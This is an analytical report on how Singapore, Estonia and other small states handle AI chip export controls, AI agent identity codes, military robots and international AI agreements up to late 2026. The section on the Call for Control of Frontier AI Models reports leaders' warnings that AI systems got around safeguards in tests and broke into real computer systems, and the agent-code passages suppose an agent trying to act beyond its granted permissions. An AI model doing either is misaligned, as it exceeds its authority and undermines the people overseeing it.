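The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The government nevertheless expects companies to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that use fraud to evade them. This explains the form of the server case, since lying to Dell about who will use a server is a crime in Singapore, while a buyer who tells the truth and finds a supplier willing to sell anyway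 may break American law without breaking Singapore's. The policy presumably also helps Singapore's relations with China, because the government can say that it punishes dishonesty rather than trade with China.

Singapore changed its enforcement more than its laws. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that existing laws were adequate, though he didn't rule out changing them. Until then, Singapore's visible cooperation with the United States had included joint sessions to explain American rules to companies. Over the next 20 months, Singapore charged five people and six companies, and American officials inspected a company in Singapore.

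That company was Megaspeed, a data-centre business whose chief executive was Alice Huang. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when American officials carried out a voluntary check at the company. If so, Singapore investigated the firm for about four months without knowing that the US was doing the same.

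Singapore also says it got little help. Supermicro's cooperation was limited, so in July 2025 the police asked the American authorities to intervene, and repeated the request several times from September. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing them with inaccurate information, and barred her from returning. Investigations into the company and six other people continue. Shanmugam told parliament that the United States had shared nothing about any Singaporean involvement in another chip-smuggling case, which American prosecutors had announced in March (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

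Singapore published its fullest account in November 2026, when it was under criticism and had reason to present itself as the more willing partner. It was still right that its police can prove someone lied about a destination only if another country tells them where the servers ended up.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Eighteen close partners, including Finland, South Korea and Taiwan, could have bought the chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, would have remained largely shut out. Singapore, Israel and Estonia were in the large middle tier, where each country's purchases would have been capped.

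The American rules measure chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was a total of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap, approved data-centre operators had separate allowances, and a government could double its cap by agreeing to American security terms.

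A cap of 50,000 chips would hardly have constrained Estonia, since it allowed one chip for every 27 inhabitants. Estonia's ranking was more awkward, because a data-centre company in Tallinn would have faced a limit that its competitors in Helsinki did not, even though Estonia and Finland both belong to the EU and NATO. Israel could have reached the cap, since the Nagel Committee later wanted 60,000 chips for a single supercomputer. Singapore might have done so too, because its data centres serve customers across the region.

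After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026.

### What governs chip purchases now

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally abolishes the diffusion rule and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence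 for chips that Amazon can bring into Singapore without one.

| | Diffusion rule (2025, never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | National cap of about 50,000 H100s | Licence required, except for American-headquartered companies |
| Israel | Same cap | Not one of the five named countries; probably no licence based on destination |
| Estonia | Same cap | Not one of the five; no licence based on destination |

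Israel's entry is less certain because the new rule also restores licence requirements for several older groups of countries, including one that contains Israel. The 2023 version exempted Israel because it was on a list of partner countries. Singapore was on the same list, which didn't protect countries for long.

A second part of the rule applies everywhere, including Israel and Estonia. Until November, Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, because American officials had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Now anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another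 embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier model requires. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. Yet the United States eased restrictions on some direct sales to China in the same year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review.

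### How much bargaining power a hub has

Tham reports that Wong responded to the November rule by offering to help enforce American controls, saying his government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. Wong thought the country could manage the loss of some transshipment business and was more worried about whether local companies and data centres could get chips. On 17 November the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

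Singapore's best asset in these talks is its cooperation, without which the United States would find diversion harder to detect. American officials need Singapore's consent to inspect a data centre there, and only Singapore's police can seize records or arrest a company's directors there. American companies with operations in Singapore also have an interest in keeping it open for business, though their exemption makes them less likely to lobby for local firms.

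Singapore's position in the chip trade is otherwise weak. It takes less than 1% of Nvidia's sales and has few other places to buy chips of this quality, so threatening to buy elsewhere would have little effect. The 22% of sales billed to Singapore gives it little leverage either, because a company can move its billing to another country far more easily than TSMC can move a factory. Pong Soon Wu argued in 2025 that a small state becomes harder to coerce as it becomes more deeply embedded in supply chains. Singapore's role in invoicing seems to have had the opposite effect, since it helped to attract the attention of American lawmakers without making the country hard to replace.

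Singapore also had little control over the timing. The rule came days after Megaspeed made headlines over a reported relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) cites experts who expect damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, but it describes the rule as an opportunity to tighten oversight too.

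So far, Singapore has mostly borne the pressure. It can probably bargain over how the controls work, for example by offering inspections in return for faster licences, but it has not shown that it can prevent the controls themselves. Companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. If the United States then removed Singapore from the list, or let vetted Singaporean companies import chips without individual licences, that would be the first good evidence that Singapore's role as a hub had won it a concession.

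## Estonia's work on cyber law, AI agents and military robots

Estonia has no data-centre industry like Singapore's, and much of its standing in technology diplomacy dates back to the cyberattacks it suffered in 2007. In April that year, the government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots broke out, and for about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers with so much traffic that many stopped working. Russia refused to help with the investigation. Estonian courts convicted only one person, a student fined for attacking the website of the prime minister's party.

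The attackers did little lasting damage, but Estonia could now speak about cyberattacks as a victim. In Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, this kind of moral standing can make even a weak state important to a norm.

### From victim to host

Estonia had already proposed a NATO cyber centre in 2004, the year it joined the alliance, but the attacks made it urgent. Seven countries founded the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn in May 2008, and it now has nearly forty members, including Japan and South Korea, which are outside NATO. The centre does research, trains officials and runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks. Its members pay for it, and it is not part of NATO's chain of command.

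NATO itself changed its policy more slowly. Estonia did not ask its allies to treat the 2007 cyberattacks as an armed attack, and it was unclear whether they could have. In 2014, NATO's leaders agreed that a cyberattack could trigger the alliance's mutual-defence clause.

The centre is best known for the Tallinn Manual, a book on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. In 2009 it invited about twenty lawyers and practitioners, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, to write down the rules they thought already bound states. The first edition (2013) has 95 rules and deals mainly with war. The second (2017) has 154 and also covers peacetime.

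Under one rule, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. If hackers opened the gates of a dam and drowned a village, the law would treat it much like bombing the dam. An operation that only closes the banks for a week is harder to classify. The experts applied a similar test to the events of 2007 and concluded that they had not reached the level of an armed attack, a conclusion that a government seeking the strongest possible protection would be unlikely to have chosen.

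The Tallinn Manual states that it expresses the experts' own opinions, and that neither NATO nor the centre's member states are responsible for them. Estonia deserves credit for hosting the work and got a good deal of publicity from the title, but the legal reasoning is that of the experts, most of whom were not Estonian. Governments have also disagreed with it. The second edition includes a rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, but Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no such specific rule in current law.

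President Kersti Kaljulaid set out Estonia's own legal position at the centre's annual conference in May 2019. A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, steps that would normally be illegal, to make the other state stop. Kaljulaid argued that friendly states should be able to take them on the victim's behalf. This would help Estonia more than most states, since a country of 1.36 million people can't retaliate very effectively alone. Her argument fits Crandall and Allan's view that small states promote norms out of national interest.

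Estonia used its seat on the UN Security Council in 2020 and 2021 to promote discussion of cyber security. In March 2020 it joined Britain and the United States in raising a cyberattack on Georgia, the first time members had discussed a specific cyberattack in the Council. During its presidency in June 2021, Estonia held the Council's first formal open debate on cyber security. Prime Minister Kaja Kallas chaired the debate, which produced no resolution.

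| Idea | Who put it forward | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| A multinational cyber-defence centre | The Estonian government, 2004 | Six joined Estonia in founding it; membership is now close to forty |
| International law applies in cyberspace | A UN group of 15 states, including Estonia, 2013 | All UN members reaffirmed it in 2021 |
| "Scale and effects" as the test for a use of force | The manual's independent experts, 2013, drawing on an older court ruling | France, Germany, the Netherlands and others use it in their official positions |
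| Countermeasures by a victim's friends | President Kaljulaid, 2019 | Costa Rica and Ireland accept them in some cases; France and Canada do not |
| Open Security Council debates on cyber security | Estonia's presidency, 2021 | South Korea held another in 2024 |

The manual's test has spread furthest, but the Estonian state did not write it. Kaljulaid's 2019 argument about countermeasures is a better candidate for a norm set by Estonia itself, because a version of it later appeared in other governments' legal positions. But lawyers had debated the idea long before then, and Costa Rica and Ireland may have reached their views independently of Estonia.

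### How much of this carries over to frontier AI

Estonia has so far played a small part in international governance of frontier AI. Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, after Estonia's term had ended. Estonia has no AI safety institute, and the European Commission represents the EU in the international network of such institutes, to which Singapore belongs. Estonia supported a proposal by Finland and Norway when it signed the 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

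The cyber precedent is also less useful than it looks. The manual's experts could work from centuries of law on war and sovereignty, and they needed nobody's permission to interpret it. There is no comparable body of law on how to test a model before release, and testers usually need the developer's cooperation. Estonia also gained authority from the 2007 cyberattacks, and it has not suffered a comparable AI disaster.

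Estonia still hosts international discussions on AI. The Tallinn Digital Summit (2026), held on 5 and 6 November, was about how to thrive in an "agentic era" and had cooperation among middle powers on its programme. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*, the speakers included Estonia's prime minister and Stuart Russell. Estonia's justice minister asked what would happen if the AI that governments rely on became a hundred times more expensive, and panellists discussed the American export controls that had shut off models for three weeks in June. Both are concerns of countries that buy their AI from others. A conference can turn such concerns into a common position, but this one appears to have produced no rule on frontier models.

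TalTech, Tallinn's technical university, collected its academics' views on small states in *AI at the gates* (2025). Holger Mölder, who teaches in its law department, thought that a shift towards deals between major powers was leaving small states less room to act, and that their best response was to make joint proposals. Maksim Jenihhin, another TalTech professor, warned that Estonia's development could stall if its engineers lost access to the best chips.

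Outsiders are sometimes more impressed with Estonia. In November 2026, Susan Perry, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI and human rights in Paris, told the Estonian Russian-language business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti that she placed great hopes in small countries and thought Estonia was ahead of the world in some respects. In June of that year, the journalist Andrei Demenkov had complained in the same newspaper that Estonia had led an internet revolution three decades ago but was now watching others lead the one in AI. These views are compatible because Perry was talking about regulating AI, while Demenkov seems to have meant using and building it.

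The closest thing Estonia has to public testing of large models is a leaderboard run by the Institute of the Estonian Language, which ranks models by their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) reports that the institute found uneven quality, with simpler, cheaper models often doing worse in Estonian. The leaderboard is useful to a school choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't test whether a model could evade its overseers or help someone build a weapon, and developers don't need to pass it.

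Estonia's academics have gone further than its government. In September 2026 Delovye Vedomosti reported that AI professors at the University of Tartu and TalTech wanted companies to slow development of the most powerful systems, though not the use of AI in general.

Jaan Tallinn, who holds no government office, is probably the Estonian with the most influence on frontier AI. He was one of the engineers who built Skype, and he put part of his fortune into research on the dangers of AI. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. In December 2026 Delovye Vedomosti reported his warning that uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity "in the next couple of years".

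Jaan Tallinn's grants and opinions are his own, and they shouldn't be counted as Estonian policy or state influence. He would have had the same money and views if the Estonian government had wanted faster AI development, and the organisations he funds are mostly British and American. He sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, but its members served in a personal capacity. His prominence may still help Estonian diplomats gain access.

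### What the EU AI Act decides for Estonia

Most binding rules on AI in Estonia come from the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their general behaviour, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses in areas including hiring, education and border control. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

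Estonia can't enforce this last set of rules itself. Only the European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, so an Estonian regulator that suspected a fault in an American model would have to ask the Commission to act. Estonia loses some independence this way but gains far more influence than its own law would give it, because its market, like Singapore's, is small.

TalTech describes Estonia as actively involved in shaping the EU AI Act. Estonian ministers had a vote on the Act. Most EU laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, and Estonia has about 0.3% of that population. All 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, so Estonia's vote was not decisive. Estonia may have changed a clause during the drafting, but there is no well-documented example.

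Estonia has been slow to implement the EU's AI Act at the national level. The EU wanted each government to name its supervisory authorities by August 2025. In February 2026 the Estonian Data Protection Authority's *Answer to request* (2026) stated that Estonia had no national AI law in force and had not yet passed the one needed to carry out the Act. The Act applies directly in every member state, but an Estonian authority must have the power to inspect and fine companies.

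The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever makes it. Suppose an Estonian company sells software that spots people in drone video. If the border guard uses it to detect people crossing the border, the company may have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. If the army uses a version made only for the battlefield, the company has no duties under the Act for that version. But if the army lends it to the police for a search, the civilian rules apply to that use.

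Estonia therefore decides for itself how its armed forces use AI, subject to the laws of war. It also decides who may act on a citizen's behalf in its public registers, the area where it has tried hardest to innovate.

### The AI ID code

On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal by his advisory board on AI to give AI agents a "personal identification code", as ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported. He wanted Estonia to be the first country to do this, and the government called it an opportunity to shape "one of the standards of the next digital age". A few days later a government spokesman said much work remained before anyone could issue the first code, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

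The plan is easier to understand alongside Estonia's existing personal codes, which Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, describes in *Built for Delegation* (2026). Every resident has an eleven-digit code that state registers, banks and pharmacies all use to refer to that person. The code is not secret. A thief who knows it still needs the person's ID card or phone and the PINs to log in or sign anything.

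Estonians can also authorise one another to act on their behalf. An accountant files a company's tax return under her own identity, using rights the company has given her, and the tax office can see who she is, whom she represents and when her authority ends. Ilves counted at least 191 separate permissions that he could grant for tax and customs alone.

Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, points out that an AI agent usually has to log in as its user, with access to everything the user can reach, so the tax office can't tell the two apart. Michal said people should not have to hand over all their rights, services and data to an agent, and wanted agents to have "limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations".

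In the design Ilves described in August, a café owner who wanted an agent to do her taxes would request a second code for the agent, probably starting with 9 so that everyone could recognise it as a machine's. The state would keep this code in a separate register, linked to her own code. She would then attach permissions to it. The government's examples were permission only to view data, to prepare a document, to draw up a payment, or to act within a set monetary limit. She might let the agent read her accounts and fill in the return but keep the right to submit it. If the agent tried to submit it anyway, the tax office's system would refuse and record the agent's attempt.

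The code would belong to the café owner and would not make the agent a legal person. Bloomberg reported in a headline that Estonia would grant bots "legal rights", which Ilves calls a misunderstanding. His article gives his personal views, not the government's, but Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, made a similar point in October, saying that the codes would not give agents identities of their own. This is quite different from the June announcement, which referred to "digital identities for AI agents".

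A second project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, studies how a public service can check what an agent may do. It has a budget of €1 million and is due to run until April 2028. It separates permission to read information, to take an action and to get a person's approval or signature, because one should not imply the next. The authority also wants to be able to withdraw permissions and trace every action to someone responsible. The project is still in analysis and testing, so the government was drafting a law on codes well before it knew how public services would verify an agent's powers.

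### Why experts called the draft dangerous

Vahtras, who used to run the e-Residency programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity, wanted to move quickly. Delovye Vedomosti reported on 19 October that ministries and others had 12 days to comment on the bill, and that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had already criticised it.

By then the plan had shrunk. Originally, both people and companies were going to register agents, and a person could have several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, says that only individuals would now be able to register agents, one each, and that the government would see how this worked before going further. A shared register would link the code to its owner, so authorities could look up whom an agent was acting for.

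Starting small is sensible for an untested system, but this version leaves out some of the most obvious users. The café owner could register an agent for her own tax return, but the company that runs the café could not register one for its accounts. If she also had an agent that bought flights, she could apparently register only one of the two. Ilves's design avoided that problem by letting one code stand for any number of agents, though its records might then show that one of her agents had acted but not which one.

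The harshest criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need ways to prove that it was the registered one and to sign, each about as secure as an ID card.

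Registering an AI agent can't stop a criminal from impersonating it. If the café owner had given her agent broad powers to save time, and it logged in with an ordinary password, a criminal who stole the password could use those powers. Under the present system, the criminal would need her card and PINs. The state would have added a less secure way into a secure system, and users might trust the agent more because the state had registered it.

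Estonia's data protection regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery. The entry would show that the café owner had registered a code, but not that she had approved a particular payment or that the agent had understood her instructions. An Estonian working group argued in its paper *Kratt Nation* that an agent's limits should be built into the systems that receive its actions. On that view, the bank's or tax office's systems stop an agent, and a register helps only if those systems check permissions each time.

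By the end of the 12 days, the State Chancellery had backed the draft but none of the ministries had, according to Daily Baltic. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November to add the agent code to the Public Information Act. Delovye Vedomosti wrote that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt.

The government has a serious case. Vahtras argued that people already let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy plane tickets, sometimes by giving them credit-card details. Waiting for a perfect system won't stop them. The Information System Authority adds that without a public system, Estonia's services could depend on private systems run by foreign companies, and that automation would help a country whose working-age population is shrinking. Ansper's objection is compatible with all of this,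 because he doesn't dispute that agents need rules, only that this bill would make them safer. The government could answer him by requiring strong authentication before any agent code worked, but that would take longer, and Estonia could no longer claim to be first.

No other country is known to have adopted the idea of an agent code, and in Estonia the bill still needed parliament's approval after the cabinet's decision. EU countries recognise one another's approved electronic identities for people and companies, but it isn't clear that this would oblige a German bank to accept an Estonian agent code.

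Even if it spread, it would address only part of the problem. A code can show who is responsible when an agent sends money to the wrong account, but not whether the model behind the agent is safe, and it can't identify an agent that somebody runs without registering it. Singapore's guide to testing agents deals more directly with safety, since it covers how an agent behaves.

### Milrem's robots and their buyers

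Estonia's best-known military robots come from Milrem Robotics, which Kuldar Väärsi founded in 2013. Its main product, THeMIS, is a low, uncrewed tracked vehicle that can carry about 1.2 tonnes. Armies mount equipment on it, such as stretchers, mine-clearing tools, machine guns or missile launchers. Milrem has also built the Type-X, a 12-tonne vehicle that can carry a cannon.

THeMIS can follow a route by itself, but a human operator controls any weapon on it, so it is not an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition. It also doesn't need a frontier model. Software that finds a path through a wood can run on a computer inside the vehicle, which is useful when the enemy jams radio links.

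Estonian soldiers took THeMIS to Mali in 2019, where it carried supplies in extreme heat. This gave Milrem a test under real conditions and a customer it could point to when selling to others. Estonia's armed forces seem to have helped the company more by using its product than by training its engineers, and there is no public evidence that either cyber conscription or the volunteer Cyber Defence Unit contributed much to its success.

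By early 2023 Milrem had sold THeMIS to 16 countries, eight of them in NATO. Several buyers, including the Netherlands, began with only a few vehicles for experiments. The war in Ukraine brought larger orders. Germany paid for 14 vehicles to evacuate the wounded and clear routes, and in 2025 the Netherlands agreed to fund more than 150. A Russian think tank had meanwhile offered one million roubles to anyone who captured a THeMIS intact. Adversaries can obtain the technology by capturing vehicles as well as through licensed exports.

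In February 2023 EDGE Group, a defence conglomerate owned by the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority stake in Milrem for an undisclosed price. The following year the Emirati armed forces ordered 20 of Milrem's robotic combat vehicles and 40 of its THeMIS vehicles, many of them armed with 30-millimetre guns. EDGE's ownership had brought Milrem one of its largest orders, which few European governments could have matched at the time.

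The sale left Estonia in control of Milrem's exports, although the owner is now foreign. Milrem is still an Estonian company, so it needs a licence from a commission led by the foreign ministry to send weapons or technical drawings abroad, even to its owner. Each EU government makes such decisions itself, applying eight agreed criteria that include human rights in the buyer's country and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on.

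That risk deserves attention here because in January 2024 a UN panel said there were credible reports that the Emirates had sent weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The Emirates deny sending them. Nobody has publicly reported Milrem's vehicles in Sudan, but Estonia has to judge whether a promise from the Emirati government is enough, much as Israel does when it licenses spyware.

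Licensing also gives Estonia less control than it seems to. Estonia can use it to stop Milrem from sending EDGE the design of a gun turret, but not to stop EDGE from choosing Milrem's directors, deciding what its engineers work on next, or hiring some of them to develop a similar vehicle in Abu Dhabi. Those engineers would still need permission to take controlled designs with them. The EU also had an interest, because it had put about €30 million into a Milrem-led project on ground robots. Under the rules of the EU's defence fund, a company controlled from outside the EU can normally take part only if its host government approves its security guarantees.

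Estonia had no general law for screening foreign investments when EDGE bought its stake in Milrem. One took effect about seven months later, in September 2023, and covers companies that make military goods. A non-EU buyer of a company like Milrem would now need the state's permission first.

The government still wants more companies of this kind. At the June meeting that produced the AI ID code, Michal's advisory board also discussed "Merepesa", a proposed test area in the Gulf of Finland for aerial, surface and underwater drones. Developers find sea trials slow and expensive to organise, and the Estonian Government sees a regional advantage in making them easier. Estonia already exports military robots on a small scale, though not frontier AI, but most of the profits from its best-known robot now go to Abu Dhabi.

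## Which AI agreements the states signed, 2024 to 2026

Governments opened four prominent AI agreements for signature between September 2024 and November 2026, and Israel, Singapore and Estonia each signed a different combination. The oldest is a human-rights treaty. The other three are political declarations from the autumn of 2026, two on the safety of frontier models and one on protecting AI supply chains. Finland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are useful comparisons because Finland helped launch one of the declarations and the UAE signed the same two as Singapore.

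### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights.

States that join the treaty must make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office used software to refuse someone's benefit, for example, that person should be able to find out that it did and contest the decision. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state can apply the same duties or take other measures to the same end. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states can exempt work that protects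 their national security.

One clause bears directly on frontier AI and obliges states to require tests of AI systems before their first use "where appropriate", which lets each government decide when to require a test. The clause put pre-deployment testing in a binding text two years before the declarations of 2026.

Israel helped to draft the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Data Phoenix lists it among six countries that took part without being members or observers of the Council of Europe. Irish Tech News reports that Israel signed on the first day, along with Iceland, Norway, Britain, the United States and the EU. But the Dutch Treaty Database showed no Israeli ratification in June 2026.

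Singapore and the UAE could not have signed the treaty, because non-members that took no part in the drafting must wait until it enters into force and then need an invitation that every party accepts. Estonia and Finland have no entries of their own in the database because the EU joined on behalf of its members. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and treaties that the EU concludes bind its member states.

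### How a small state could bring the treaty into force

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. If nobody besides the EU has ratified, four more parties must do so.

If, for example, Iceland, Moldova and Norway ratify and Israel follows on 10 March 2027, Israel's ratification would be the fifth. The treaty would then enter into force on 1 July 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month wait, and would bind only those that had ratified.

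Each ratification counts equally, whatever the country's size. All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, but the EU has joined in their place, so the three required ratifications will presumably have to come from the other 19 members. At least 14 of these had signed by June 2026, including Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which each have fewer than half a million inhabitants. Any three of those four could meet the requirement by ratifying, even if Britain and Norway did not.

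This gives a small state limited influence. The negotiators settled the wording in 2024, so a state that ratifies now can't change it, and another signatory could easily ratify in its place. Its ratification would mostly affect when the treaty enters into force, which could matter to Singapore and the UAE because they can't join before then. Estonia and Finland don't ratify the treaty individually.

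### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders warn that AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. They make three demands:

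1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory pre-deployment testing, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

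The demand for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders address it to companies and do not undertake to pass laws that would compel them. A laboratory could make testing mandatory in its own rules and later change them. The third demand is also cautious, since governments can explore an institution for years without creating one.

The launch list has the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It includes Estonia, Singapore and the UAE but not Israel. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Even with 21 countries, the Call had about a third of the states needed to reach Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, and neither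 of the two critical states.

The organisers left the text open for other leaders to endorse. Israel does not appear to have done so by early December.

Finland and Norway have kept working on it. They hosted the online meeting in October at which Singapore's prime minister proposed his incident-reporting pilot. Norway will make the safety of frontier models its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic-Baltic forum gives the two countries the kind of organisation norm entrepreneurs need to work from, but its eight members are neighbours, and none hosts a leading laboratory.

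### How the Call changed in Paris

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

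The signatories committed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to make everyone in the AI business accountable according to their role, and to set up systems for reporting incidents and giving early warnings. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties.

It is less strict than the Call on testing. Developers promised to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. A company that already invites outside testers may not have to change anything. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. This is a demanding promise, but it requires almost nothing in a country without such standards.

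Other parts go further than the Call. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so others can compare them. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers without losing their jobs. But the proposed international institution became only a promise to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

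The Paris text is the best evidence that Finland and Norway set a norm. Its signatories name the Call among the efforts they are building on. Four of the nine governments that signed the Paris text (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain) had not signed the Call, but within seven weeks they had accepted a softened version of it, together with two of the leading American laboratories. That still doesn't meet the test for a norm-setter, because the text is a declaration rather than a law, a contract or a testing routine. The idea was not new either, since the signatories also cite the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. A British rule on testing in 2027 might therefore owe more to those commitments than to Finland or Norway.

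### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group that tries to secure the materials, chips, energy and data centres AI depends on. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) records that the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea founded it in December 2025. By August 2026 its founding declaration had 25 signatories.

Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding, as Singapore's digital ministry pointed out two days after the signing. MDDI (2025) presented the meeting as a chance for companies and investors, and a senior civil servant, not a minister, represented Singapore there. The Carnegie Endowment published a less neutral interpretation, in which Pax Silica promotes American technology abroad to contain China's. In return, the United States offers trusted partners access to the "full stack", from chips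 to finished AI services.

The group held a second summit in June 2026, where 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The UAE and Estonia both signed it, and Estonia became an observer in Pax Silica on the same day. Foreign minister Margus Tsahkna described Estonia as "involved in shaping the decisions" in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), which seems to overstate an observer's role.

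Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to the US State Department's release, reported in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026), the declaration deals with sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology includes software, know-how and manufacturing capacity whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks.

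The signatories proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure hubs for storing and moving goods
- security and resilience

The groups are supposed to turn shared aims into practical cooperation. For example, a group on supply chains might compare how each country vets buyers of large chip orders. It could recommend a common form for buyers, but it couldn't make Qatar or India use it.

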